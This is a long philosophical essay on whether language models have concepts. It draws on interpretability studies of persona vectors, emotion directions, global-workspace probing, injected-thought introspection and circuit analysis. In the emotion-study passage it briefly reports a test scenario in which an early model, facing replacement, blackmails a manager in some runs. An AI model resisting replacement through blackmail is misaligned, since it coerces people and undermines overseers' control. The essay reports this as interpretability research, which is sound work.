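Persona vectors give a better reason to attribute preferences to personas than to attribute concepts to them. In one study that Beckmann and Butlin cite, a direction that tracks a model's preferences was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for phishing emails when the model took the assistant persona. When it took the evil persona, the same direction became strongly active for phishing. The preference changed, but both personas had to recognise a phishing email in order to like or dislike it. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that personas largely share their underlying circuits. If so, both personas would use the same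 circuits for bridges, and it would be more natural to attribute the concept of a bridge to the instance or the running model than to either persona.

### Whose emotion an emotion feature tracks

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied how a model's internal directions relate to the characters in a conversation. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, such as "afraid" or "calm". They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which gave one direction per emotion.

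These directions affect what the model does. In a test scenario, the model plays an AI assistant that learns that a company is about to replace it, and that the manager responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction made blackmail considerably more common, and adding the "calm" direction made it less common.

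The researchers found that the emotion directions, including the "desperate" direction, don't specifically track Claude's own emotions. On the user's words they mostly reflected the user's emotion, and just before the reply they reflected the tone of the coming reply. Across eight test prompts, the two sets of readings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11). The model also had separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion. These worked the same way for the user and the assistant, and they hardly changed when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

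In one example, the "terrified" direction seems to have reflected the danger a user was in rather than anyone's feelings. The user wrote that he felt great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. The direction was more active on this message than on the same message with a safe dose, though he wasn't terrified in either.

Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect a character's lasting emotion, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. It did well on their own dialogues, but in ordinary text it responded to little that was recognisably emotional. They concluded that any lasting emotional state must take a more complicated form or be recovered from stored information when the model needs it. So the directions they found track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whoever it belongs to, rather than the emotions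 of the model or its usual character in particular.

The researchers call the resulting behaviour "functional emotions" without claiming that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that these states don't narrow attention or speed up decisions as emotions do, and concludes that the model has learned to represent emotional concepts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also takes the study as strong evidence about emotion concepts but not about complete emotions. Neither paper undermines the evidence about concepts. A novelist needs the concept of fear to write a frightened hero, but she doesn't need to be afraid, and she uses the same concept for the villain and for herself. If the directions work like that, the fear belongs to whichever character the text describes and the concept belongs to whatever produces the text, though the study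 can't show that this is a thinker.

### The possibility that there is no thinker

Perhaps a language model has only subpersonal processes. Such processes can do a lot without a thinker. In the immune system, for example, some cells recognise the measles virus, and after one infection they respond to it faster for decades. Immunologists explain this by describing cells and molecules, without asking what in us has the concept of measles. Someone could explain the chatbot's responses about bridges in the same way, without asking what in it has the concept of a bridge.

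Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal and machine sentience, denies that anything lasts from one step of a conversation to the next in the way a mind would. As Beckmann and Butlin report his argument, each step is a separate run of the network, connected to the last only by the transcript and the shared weights. He calls the apparent conversational partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Birch is writing about consciousness, but his argument would also apply to concepts. Each run produces one token, and the chatbot needs many tokens to give its reason for saying that a pier isn't a bridge. No single run gives that reason, so if nothing lasts across the runs, nothing applies the concept for a reason.

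Beckmann and Butlin's attention streams are a good answer to the claim that only the transcript connects the steps. Their edited model described itself differently although the transcript was the same, and the claim can't explain that difference. But rich connections aren't enough to make something a thinker, since tomorrow's weather also depends on today's in countless ways. The connections show only that a thinker, if there is one, could last through the conversation.

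People ordinarily talk about chatbots as knowing and wanting things, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that this is a reason to attribute mental states to language models, though further evidence could overturn it. The argument covers states we can understand without strong metaphysical commitments, such as knowledge, beliefs and desires. The paper recommends more caution about consciousness.

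Having a concept of a bridge seems to belong in the same category as knowledge, at least if having a concept is an ability. Ana will say that the chatbot understood what a bridge is, but by "the chatbot" she could mean the assistant, the conversation or the product, and she has never needed to choose. Ordinary practice therefore supports the claim that something in a chatbot has the concept, but doesn't settle which thing. The support is also weaker than it is for people, because we learned the practice on human beings, and each human body has only one person.

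### What each view needs from a bearer

The argument from levels still holds if there is no thinker, because then nothing would apply a concept, including the features. But in that case the objector can't tell interpretability researchers to study the thinker instead of its parts.

The realizer reply needs a bearer, because the claim that a state realizes a concept in a system $x$ is incomplete until we specify $x$. If $x$ is a thread that passes from one model to another, the concept has a different core realizer after the switch. Davies required one common cause behind all of a thinker's performances with a concept, so he would have to deny that such a thread is a single thinker, as Beckmann and Butlin do for their own reasons. A realizer theorist therefore has a reason to prefer the virtual instance or the running model as the bearer, since in each of these one set of directions underlies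 every answer about bridges.

Someone who holds that features are concepts can leave open what possesses them, as long as something does. The bridge direction is the same whether we attribute the concept to the running model, the instance or the persona, so researchers could identify the concept first and look for its owner later. But Fodor held that concepts are parts of thoughts, and if nothing in a language model thinks, there are no thoughts for the direction to be part of. On his view the direction would then not be a concept, though it would still be what most interpretability researchers already take it to be, an internal representation that affects the output.

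The pattern view is the most permissive, because it lets us attribute a concept to anything we can predict better by doing so. To predict how the chatbot will classify a drawbridge, we need only attribute the concept of a bridge to the running model. To predict its use of "mournway", we have to attribute to this conversation a concept that the model's other conversations lack. To predict what Tom will say when he first sees a bridge, Ana should assume that he doesn't know what it is.

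## When a feature's content becomes available to the system as a whole

Ana's kidneys respond to the amount of salt in her blood, so something in her carries information about it, but she doesn't know how much there is. Similarly, a feature in Claude could carry information about bridges and affect some of the output without the running model as a whole having that information. Evans thought that a person has a piece of information only once it is an input to her reasoning. Stephen Stich had asked a similar question about belief a few years earlier, and his answer is easier to turn into experiments.

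### Stich's two marks

The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a young woman that were identical except that one had been retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched picture, but they couldn't say why, and most could not find any difference. Some state in each man must have registered the size of the pupils and influenced his opinion, yet it seems wrong to say that he *believed* the pupils were larger. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls such states subdoxastic and asks how they differ from beliefs.

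His first answer is access to consciousness. If you ask a cooperative adult about something she believes, she will generally say that she believes it, and she will be aware of thinking it. Speakers can't do this with the rules of their grammar, so linguists can't learn those rules just by asking them.

Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Stich imagines someone who thinks that if English has a certain rule, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she reads in a journal that English has the rule, and believes it, she will conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if only her language system stores the rule, she will go on speaking in accordance with it and conclude nothing about Chomsky.

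Beliefs can have many causes as well as many effects. Béla Julesz showed people a random pattern of dots, one copy to each eye, with a patch of dots shifted sideways in one copy. They saw the patch float in front of the rest or behind it, so something in the visual system must measure the shift. A viewer could come to *believe* that the dots had shifted by reading an instrument or listening to a friend, but neither would put her visual system into the state that measures the shift.

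Hess's men are a harder case, because some of them might have noticed the pupils if he had asked. Stich thinks the question would have given those men a new belief, whereas asking someone for her mother's maiden name brings out a belief she already had. Before the question, the information about the pupils affected the men's opinions about attractiveness and almost nothing else.

Stich accepted that subdoxastic states represent things, and even that inferences take place among them. So someone who denies that features are concepts could use his distinction to claim, more modestly than Bennett and Hacker, that the Golden Gate feature represents the bridge but Claude can't do anything with the information beyond a few fixed effects. Stich was writing about beliefs, and a state that represents only the bridge is not a belief, but his criteria also apply to features. We can ask whether the system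 can say what the content is, and whether it can combine that content with whatever else it represents.

Stich closed his paper by asking why access to consciousness and free inferential use should go together. He suspected that this was no accident, and joked that if he had inferred it, he had no access to the premises.

The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks one could be present without the other, and that only one of them matters. In his 2019 post *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, named after Stich's paper, he imagines a stored rule of grammar that leads someone to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although she has no inclination to judge the rule true when she considers it. Smithies says she would be irrational to draw this conclusion, so the stored rule is not a belief. On his view, a belief is a disposition to make a conscious judgement, and "conscious" means that there is something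 it is like to make it.

### Criteria that an experiment can test

If Smithies is right, nobody can find out whether Claude has beliefs without finding out whether it has experiences. We can set that question aside by using a distinction from Ned Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Block separates phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, from access-consciousness, which a state has when it is available for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. Researchers can test for this availability in a network, whether or not it experiences anything.

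| Criterion | A test in a network | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Change the state and see whether the model's answer to a direct question changes to match | Models learn to talk about minds from text, so a report alone proves little |
| Free inferential use | Make one change and see whether answers to many different questions follow it | A failure may mean that the researchers changed the wrong state |
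| Integration into behaviour | Remove the state and see what the model does differently | Reflexes and grammar would pass too |
| Use independent of the stimulus | Look for the state when nothing in the text at hand concerns its content | An idle or accidental activation could look the same |
| Phenomenal consciousness | No agreed test | It assumes an answer to the question about experience |

Integration into behaviour is the easiest criterion to meet. Someone can believe that oranges aren't green without ever having thought about it, and we can tell because she leaves them in the bowl when we ask for green fruit. But English speakers also follow a rule for ordering adjectives that few of them could state. They say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house". Behaviour fits the content in both cases, so this criterion alone doesn't separate beliefs from Stich's subdoxastic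 states.

Verbal report covers two abilities, answering questions about the world and answering questions about one's own beliefs. Stich points out that a toddler can agree that the cat is under the sofa before she can answer the question "Do you believe that?" Answering questions about the cat requires access to the content, while answering questions about her belief also requires a grasp of her own states. A model could have the first ability without the second, and only the first seems necessary for possessing a concept.

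### Information that only a probe can read

Much research on networks relies on weaker evidence than any of these criteria require. It shows that a separate classifier, called a probe, can read a property from the activations, but the network may not use that property, as with Lovering and Pavlick's layout directions.

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) compared what a probe can decode from a model's activations with the model's answers. They gave models the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire and asked them to name which of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, each statement belonged to. They did their detailed work on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, where they looked for neurons that were more active for one trait's statements than for the others'. Then they raised the neurons for a wrong trait to very high values and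 lowered those for the right trait to very low ones.

When they did this to 30% of the units in one layer, a probe at that layer gave the wrong trait in up to about 80% of cases, and the wrong trait was seldom anything other than the target. But changing that single layer had almost no effect on the word the model produced. When they changed 30% of the units across the whole model, the word moved to the target in at most about half the cases, and attempts to produce "agreeableness" often produced "extraversion" instead.

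An objector who relies on Stich should count the probe results only as information in a part of the system. A realizer theorist should look only at the model's words. By that evidence, the neurons are poor candidates for the core realizers of five separate concepts, because intervening on one trait so often produces another. For a pattern theorist, whether the model has the concept of extraversion depends on how well it sorts and discusses people, which none of these interventions measured.

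The experiment doesn't show that the model couldn't use the information in these neurons. If other components carry the same information, the model may have gone on using those. The experiment was also narrow, with 60 sentences and a one-word answer, and forcing nearly a third of the units to extreme values may have unpredictable effects. It does show that we can't predict what the model will say from a successful change in a probe's reading.

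### Words the model is ready to say

Global workspace theory, an account of human access-consciousness, holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly without access to one another. A content becomes available for reasoning and speech when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that the other processes can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their study is the most direct test so far for Stich's marks in a neural network.

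They began with report. A small change to the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ spreads through the later layers and alters the activations $h$ at the final layer, both at that token and at later tokens $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over positions and over a thousand ordinary texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

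The final activations determine the model's score for every token in its vocabulary. So combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns final activations into scores yields one direction for each token. Activity along that direction makes the model more disposed to say the token, now or later. The average matters because many directions may happen to make "salt" more likely in a single recipe, but only some do so across a thousand unrelated texts. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for $J_\ell$.

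Usually about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, in layers roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Most sparse autoencoder features lie outside this set, and many of those concern syntax and bookkeeping.

The method selects directions for their effect on words, so they affect what the model reports, as expected. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was active just before the answer, and when they swapped it for the "rugby" direction, the model said "Rugby". They also split the whole internal representation of a concept into a part made of these directions and a part containing everything else. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59%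 of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the other part.

More surprisingly, the model also uses the same directions in reasoning it doesn't write out. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps made the answer that fit the new concept the top-ranked one 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

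They tested free use by making one swap and asking many questions. When they swapped "China" in for "France", a prompt about the capital of France produced China's capital, and the answers about language and continent changed to match. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

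Camp required a thinker to be able to represent things that are not in front of her, and other experiments bear on this kind of stimulus-independent use. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and "orange" was active while it wrote the word "crookedly". When they told it *not* to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying the same sentence, "bridge" was active anyway, and so was "damn". Holding a concept in mind through an unrelated task looks like a modest form of the ability Camp described, although in the second case the instruction had named the bridge.

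The clearest link with Stich comes from tasks that did not need these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for an author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Whatever keeps the model writing Spanish plays a role like that of a speaker's stored grammar.

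A second case resembles Hess's photographs. A model that continues a text with lines of even length has to track how long each line is. While the model was only continuing the text, no number was active among the verbalizable directions, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties for those in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers became active and the model answered 46. The swap changed this answer to 65, and when they asked for the number's first letter, it changed the answer from F to S. The information was in the network all along, but the model could report it or reason from it only after being asked a question that required it.

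This begins to answer Stich's puzzle. Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions because they were ready for speech, and the model turned out to use them for inference as well. A training experiment supports the connection. The researchers taught Claude Haiku 4.5 what to say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. Its dishonesty score on one set of cases fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody interrupted it in the tests. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honest", the score rose back to 0.22. On a second set of cases, removing them undid only part of the improvement.

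These results should please a realizer theorist. The preeclampsia experiment concerned one question about one patient, so it didn't show a single state that affects many different answers. The France experiment does show one, because a single swap replaces the label of a whole row in Evans's grid and the cells in that row change with it. The swap worked in only about half the trials, even at double strength, so the model may hold some concepts in a form these directions don't capture. A pattern theorist learns less, since she already credited Claude with the concept of France because of its answers, but she gains a reason to expect those answers to be consistent with its answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

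Whether the experiment should change the objector's mind depends on her argument. Bennett and Hacker could say that the experiment describes the vehicle of an ability more precisely but doesn't change what the bearer of that ability is. Someone who argued that Claude lacks the information in its features because that information has only a few fixed effects should change her mind about these contents. She can still ask for a reason to think that the system applying them is a thinker.

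### Doubts about the workspace

The lens picks out directions with large average effects on the output, so a change along them should alter answers more than an equal change elsewhere. This may explain part of the difference between 59% and 5%. It can't explain why the same swap changes the name of a Spanish author but leaves the Spanish prose unchanged, so the selective results are more persuasive than the comparison of percentages.

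The distinction between flexible and automatic tasks is less firm than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need these directions. It would then be trivially true that automatic tasks don't need them. They also say they can't predict whether a new task will be flexible or automatic.

The lens also finds only concepts with a one-token name, and it produces a list. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the list doesn't show which concept the model is applying to which, just as a sum of directions doesn't distinguish John loving Mary from Mary loving John.

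Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, but an online post, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from experts whom the researchers invited. Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped to develop the theory that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they exchanged questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the study was still changing, partly in response to these exchanges. This probably improved the study, but it isn't an independent replication.

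Gurnee and colleagues list ways in which Claude differs from the theory's account of the brain. They found no clearly separate specialised processors, and content spreads forward through the layers without the feedback loops the theory describes. They take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

### Reporting an injected thought

Gurnee and colleagues mostly tested whether a model can use a content. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether a model can tell that it has one. He recorded the activations that went with a concept, added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one example, he injected the difference between the activations for text in capitals and those for ordinary text, and Claude Opus 4.1 said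 it noticed a thought about loudness or shouting.

The timing makes this more than ordinary steering. Golden Gate Claude could have worked out that something was wrong by reading its own answers, which kept returning to the bridge. In Lindsey's successful cases, the model said it detected a thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own words.

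Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. It never claimed to detect one in 100 trials without an injection, so it wasn't simply answering yes every time. Injections worked best about two thirds of the way through the network. Weak ones went unnoticed, and very strong ones made the model's answers confused.

In another test, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually apologised and said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and offer an explanation. The injection worked best at an earlier layer, which suggests that the model has several narrow mechanisms for checking its own states rather than a general one.

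*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) repeated the main experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and found the same 20%, but performance collapsed when the question was reworded or made multiple choice. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was, with up to 70% correct where guessing would give 25%. A system that can detect an injection's strength without recognising its content has something less than access to that content.

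Gurnee and colleagues tried a variant with their verbalizable directions. They wrote the beginning of the model's answer, in which it claimed to have detected a thought, and its most likely next word was "elephant". "Elephant" had already been active among the directions while the model was reading the question. When they injected "lightning" at that stage instead, the model usually named lightning, and it didn't use the word anywhere else in its reply. They then switched off the top 1% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carry these directions, and the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Because the researchers had written the claim of detection themselves, the variant tests which thought the model names, not whether it can tell that there is one.

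In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that models can't introspect at all, however accurate their reports are. One of her reasons is that they base their reports on public text, which would support a judgement about another system just as well. If I see a sunburnt arm in a crowded mirror, I can wonder whether it is mine, but if I feel a sunburn, I can't wonder whose it is. This is a good point against the experiment she was criticising, in which a model guessed one of its own settings from text it had written. It is weaker against Lindsey's experiment, where the text is the same with and without the injection. She also argues that self-monitoring is everywhere in complex systems and so can't be enough for introspection, and that a model has no lasting subject for its reports to be about.

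This has little bearing on concepts. The low detection rate doesn't count against Claude's having the concept of loudness, since even a toddler can think that the cat is under the sofa without saying anything about her beliefs. A realizer theorist can treat the 20% as a measure of one unusual connection, the one that leads from a state to reports about it. A pattern theorist should say that Claude shows a faint pattern of self-knowledge, and an objector can accept both descriptions.

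### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Sometimes a model gives a fluent but false account of its own processing. In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced the features the model used to complete "36+59=". Some features estimated the sum, while others looked up its last digit from the final digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

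Children learn to add this way, and Claude had read many descriptions of the method. It had presumably learned its own method from getting sums right in training, without any description. Both methods give the same answer, so the difference would not have shown in the conversation.

The last-digit features look subdoxastic by the test of access, since the model could not report them. Their range of use is wider than one might expect. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a journal citation, where the model predicted the year of publication by, in effect, adding the volume number to the year the journal began. But the feature is only used for arithmetic, whereas someone who believes that 6 and 9 make 15 could also use that belief to correct a child's homework or win a bet.

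People also give false accounts of their own behaviour. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who had to choose among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they had chosen it for the quality of the fabric and denied that its position had affected them. We don't conclude that they lacked the concept of quality, and Claude's false account isn't by itself a good reason to think it lacks the concept of addition.

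It does raise a difficulty for Davies's version of the realizer reply. If the model explains addition with one set of states and adds with another, the common cause that Davies requires is missing. The objector can add that carrying the 1, the reason Claude gave, justifies the answer 95 but isn't why Claude gave that answer. This isn't a problem for a pattern theorist, because Claude adds correctly and describes a correct method. She just shouldn't credit Claude with a true belief about how it did this sum.

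Later work suggests that only part of a calculation is available to the rest of the system. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the verbalizable directions for 21, 42 and 49 came to the top in that order as processing moved through the layers. These intermediate results were available to the rest of the system, but the steps that produced them may not have been, much as most adults know that 6 and 9 make 15 but can't say how they know.

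### Good definitions and bad examples

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which a model explains a concept correctly and then can't use it. They called this "Potemkin" understanding, after the sham villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When they asked it to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and it could then say that it didn't.

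*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then measured how often models failed to use a concept they had defined correctly, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them to fit the concept.

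They explain the gap by how examinations work. An examiner can infer from a few good questions that a student understands, because people misunderstand things in only so many ways. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, the same questions may not reveal this. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* similarly argues that we can usually infer from a person's good explanation that they will also predict and diagnose well, because human abilities tend to come together. In language models these abilities can depend on different mechanisms, so we can't safely make the same inference.

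These results are a problem for any test that relies on report alone. A pattern theorist should take them most seriously, because when we attribute a concept to a model, we don't expect it to define the concept correctly and then give wrong examples. She could say that such a model has the concept to a limited degree. The objector will compare the model to Evans's phrasebook speaker, whose entry for "What is an ABAB rhyme?" is connected to nothing else.

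The figures come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often current models fail in this way. Rhyme is also a hard test for language models because they receive tokens and not sounds, and a poet who had never heard English might do no better. Mancoridis and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, so they couldn't tell whether a model that failed had no usable state for the concept or had one that something else overrode.

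Researchers could use the swapping method to distinguish these possibilities. They could swap the model's internal state for ABAB with its state for AABB, in which neighbouring lines rhyme, then ask for a definition and a poem. If both changed, the model would be using one state for both tasks, and a realizer theorist would look for the fault in the process that finds rhyming words. If only the definition changed, the model would have a content that it could report but not use when writing a poem, which would meet half of what Stich required.

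## Whether one concept corresponds to one feature

An experimenter who swaps a model's state for ABAB with its state for AABB assumes that the model has one state for each pattern. Realizer theorists make the same assumption when they speak of *the* state that plays a concept's role. Researchers were already debating whether neural networks have such states when the networks were tiny.

### Networks without separate beliefs

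Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that a network's individual units, or neurons, lie below the level of concepts. One network of the time learned the past tenses of English verbs, and its units stood for things like "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Speakers don't think in those terms when they say "go". The network represented "go" as a large pattern of activity over many units, each of which took part in many other patterns. Smolensky also held that a description in terms of concepts could only approximate the complete and exact description in terms of units.

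A feature is a mixture of many units' activations, which is roughly the kind of pattern that Smolensky thought could match a concept. His second claim causes more difficulty for interpretability research because, if it is right, autoencoders will always leave part of a network's activity unexplained, as they do now, however much the method improves.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) drew a more drastic conclusion about beliefs in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They thought that ordinary talk treats each belief as a separate state with its own content and effects. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train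 no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. We assume that there is a fact about whether he reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

Ramsey and his co-authors then built a network for which such questions seem to have no answer. It had 16 input units, four middle units and one output unit, and they trained it to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. Each sentence paired one of three animals with one of seven properties. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in its training set. But no part of the network stored the information that dogs have fur. Each answer depended on many connections, and each connection affected many answers. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs",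 its connections differed from the first network's in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added sentence.

They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They left open whether human memory does work like this.

The main reply is that ordinary talk about beliefs implies nothing about internal architecture. As Egan points out, children attribute beliefs competently without any view of how brains are organised. On this reply, saying that Clouseau reasoned from the train might mean only that he would have changed his mind on hearing that the train was running again, but not on hearing that the hotel had reopened. A system could have those dispositions without storing the two beliefs in different places. Ramsey and colleagues considered identifying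 beliefs with dispositions, but objected that the dispositions in their network are inseparable, so one can't be active while another is inactive. That is plausible for a toy network with four hidden units, but it may not hold for other kinds of network.

They also conceded that finding a hidden, discrete encoding in such a network would seriously undermine their argument, and they left it to their critics to show that one was likely. Sparse autoencoders in effect search for that encoding. The features for the bridge and for preeclampsia are evidence that critics lacked in 1990, although this evidence bears more on concepts than on beliefs.

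### The relay jury

Networks trained on huge amounts of text therefore seem to have more identifiable parts than Ramsey's did, but not one part per concept. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, by Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann, compares a language model to a jury that sits in relays. Every morning a new panel reads the notes that earlier panels left on a table and adds its own. Some jurors have relevant expertise, others judge witnesses by their manner, and nobody presides. On the last day the jury has to give one verdict, which might have been the same without several of the jurors. The panels correspond to the model's layers, the table to the running total of activations that every layer reads and adds to, and the verdict to the next token.

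Even one step in one answer can involve several features. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and in the simplified diagram of its processing, a single item labelled *Texas* links the city to the answer. That item stands for several Texas-related features that together make this link. The model also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas. The preeclampsia features were a similar group, which the researchers put together by hand.

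Other parts of a model are more compact. Queloz and Beckmann report a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for many kinds of addition, including months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Asked what month comes eight months after June, the model turns June into 6 and adds 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. These shared neurons come close to the single common cause that Davies required. But they carry out several calculations in parallel, and some of these don't determine the answer on their own. For example, one gives the same result for 4, 9, 14 and 19.

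### Twenty circuits for one task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a task has one mechanism. The task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The researchers treated GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as a network of about 32,500 connections between components. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections.

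The first set had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289. Each chose the right name every time, but they had only 96 connections in common:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{96}{2351} \approx 4.1\%$$

Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, so the real overlap is roughly twice what chance would give but still small. Over twenty searches with the penalty, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one set and 11 appeared in all twenty. Without the penalty, the figures were 6,560 and 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found this way is one valid mechanism among many and should not be called *the* mechanism for the task.

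Their own results suggest a more qualified conclusion. The twenty sets share eleven connections, whereas twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly share none. Those eleven alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them were enough for 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy from 100% to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between two names. So the model's accuracy seems to depend on the three together, though no single one is indispensable. Chen and colleagues answer that when they split the sentences into two types by word order and searched each type separately, they found good circuits that used none of the three.

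Even if a circuit is sufficient when everything else is off, the model may not use it. Removing the first circuit and leaving everything else on reduced accuracy to 46%, although 93% of the second circuit was still in place. The search favours circuits whose removal disables the model, so low accuracy is to be expected. But the result still suggests that the second circuit was not a backup that could immediately replace the first.

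### Sound procedures and wrong answers

When a model has several mechanisms for a task, those that favor the wrong answer can outweigh one that favors the right answer. In an example from Kim, Valentino and Freitas, models tend to accept that all apples are fruits, given that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits. They are less likely to accept that all apples are institutions, given that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, though this argument is equally valid. The syllogism circuit supports the valid conclusion both times, but in the second case mechanisms that respond to plausibility outweigh it.

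A model can also have accurate information and misapply it. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to predict a Manhattan taxi's next turn from its starting point, destination and turns so far. The model's predicted turns were nearly always legal, but they sometimes implied streets that could not exist. The model also did much worse when the researchers forced the taxi to turn away from its destination three quarters of the time. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map of New ...".

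Beckmann and Queloz, with André Freitas, later recovered a faithful map of Manhattan from the same model's activations. They traced the errors to a later step, in which the model marks its own position on the map. After forced detours, or on trips twice as long as those in training, it marks the position too weakly. Noise then builds up until the wrong intersection becomes active and the model makes an illegal turn. This example shows how a failure can mislead, but the diagnosis comes from a study not yet published.

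*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* sets four conditions on understanding to deal with such cases. The conditions concern *sound circuitry*, meaning features, connections and circuits that match the relevant structure of a subject closely enough that the model answers correctly when it uses them.

| Condition | What happens if the model doesn't meet it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The model has nothing sound to use | A model classified film reviews well, but by relying on actors' names |
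| Recruited | The input doesn't activate the sound circuitry | Some arithmetic mechanisms in Llama 3 respond only to certain ranges of numbers |
| Correctly recruited | The circuitry is active but misapplied | The taxi model marks its position too weakly |
| In control | Other mechanisms decide the output | Plausibility outweighs logic in the syllogisms |

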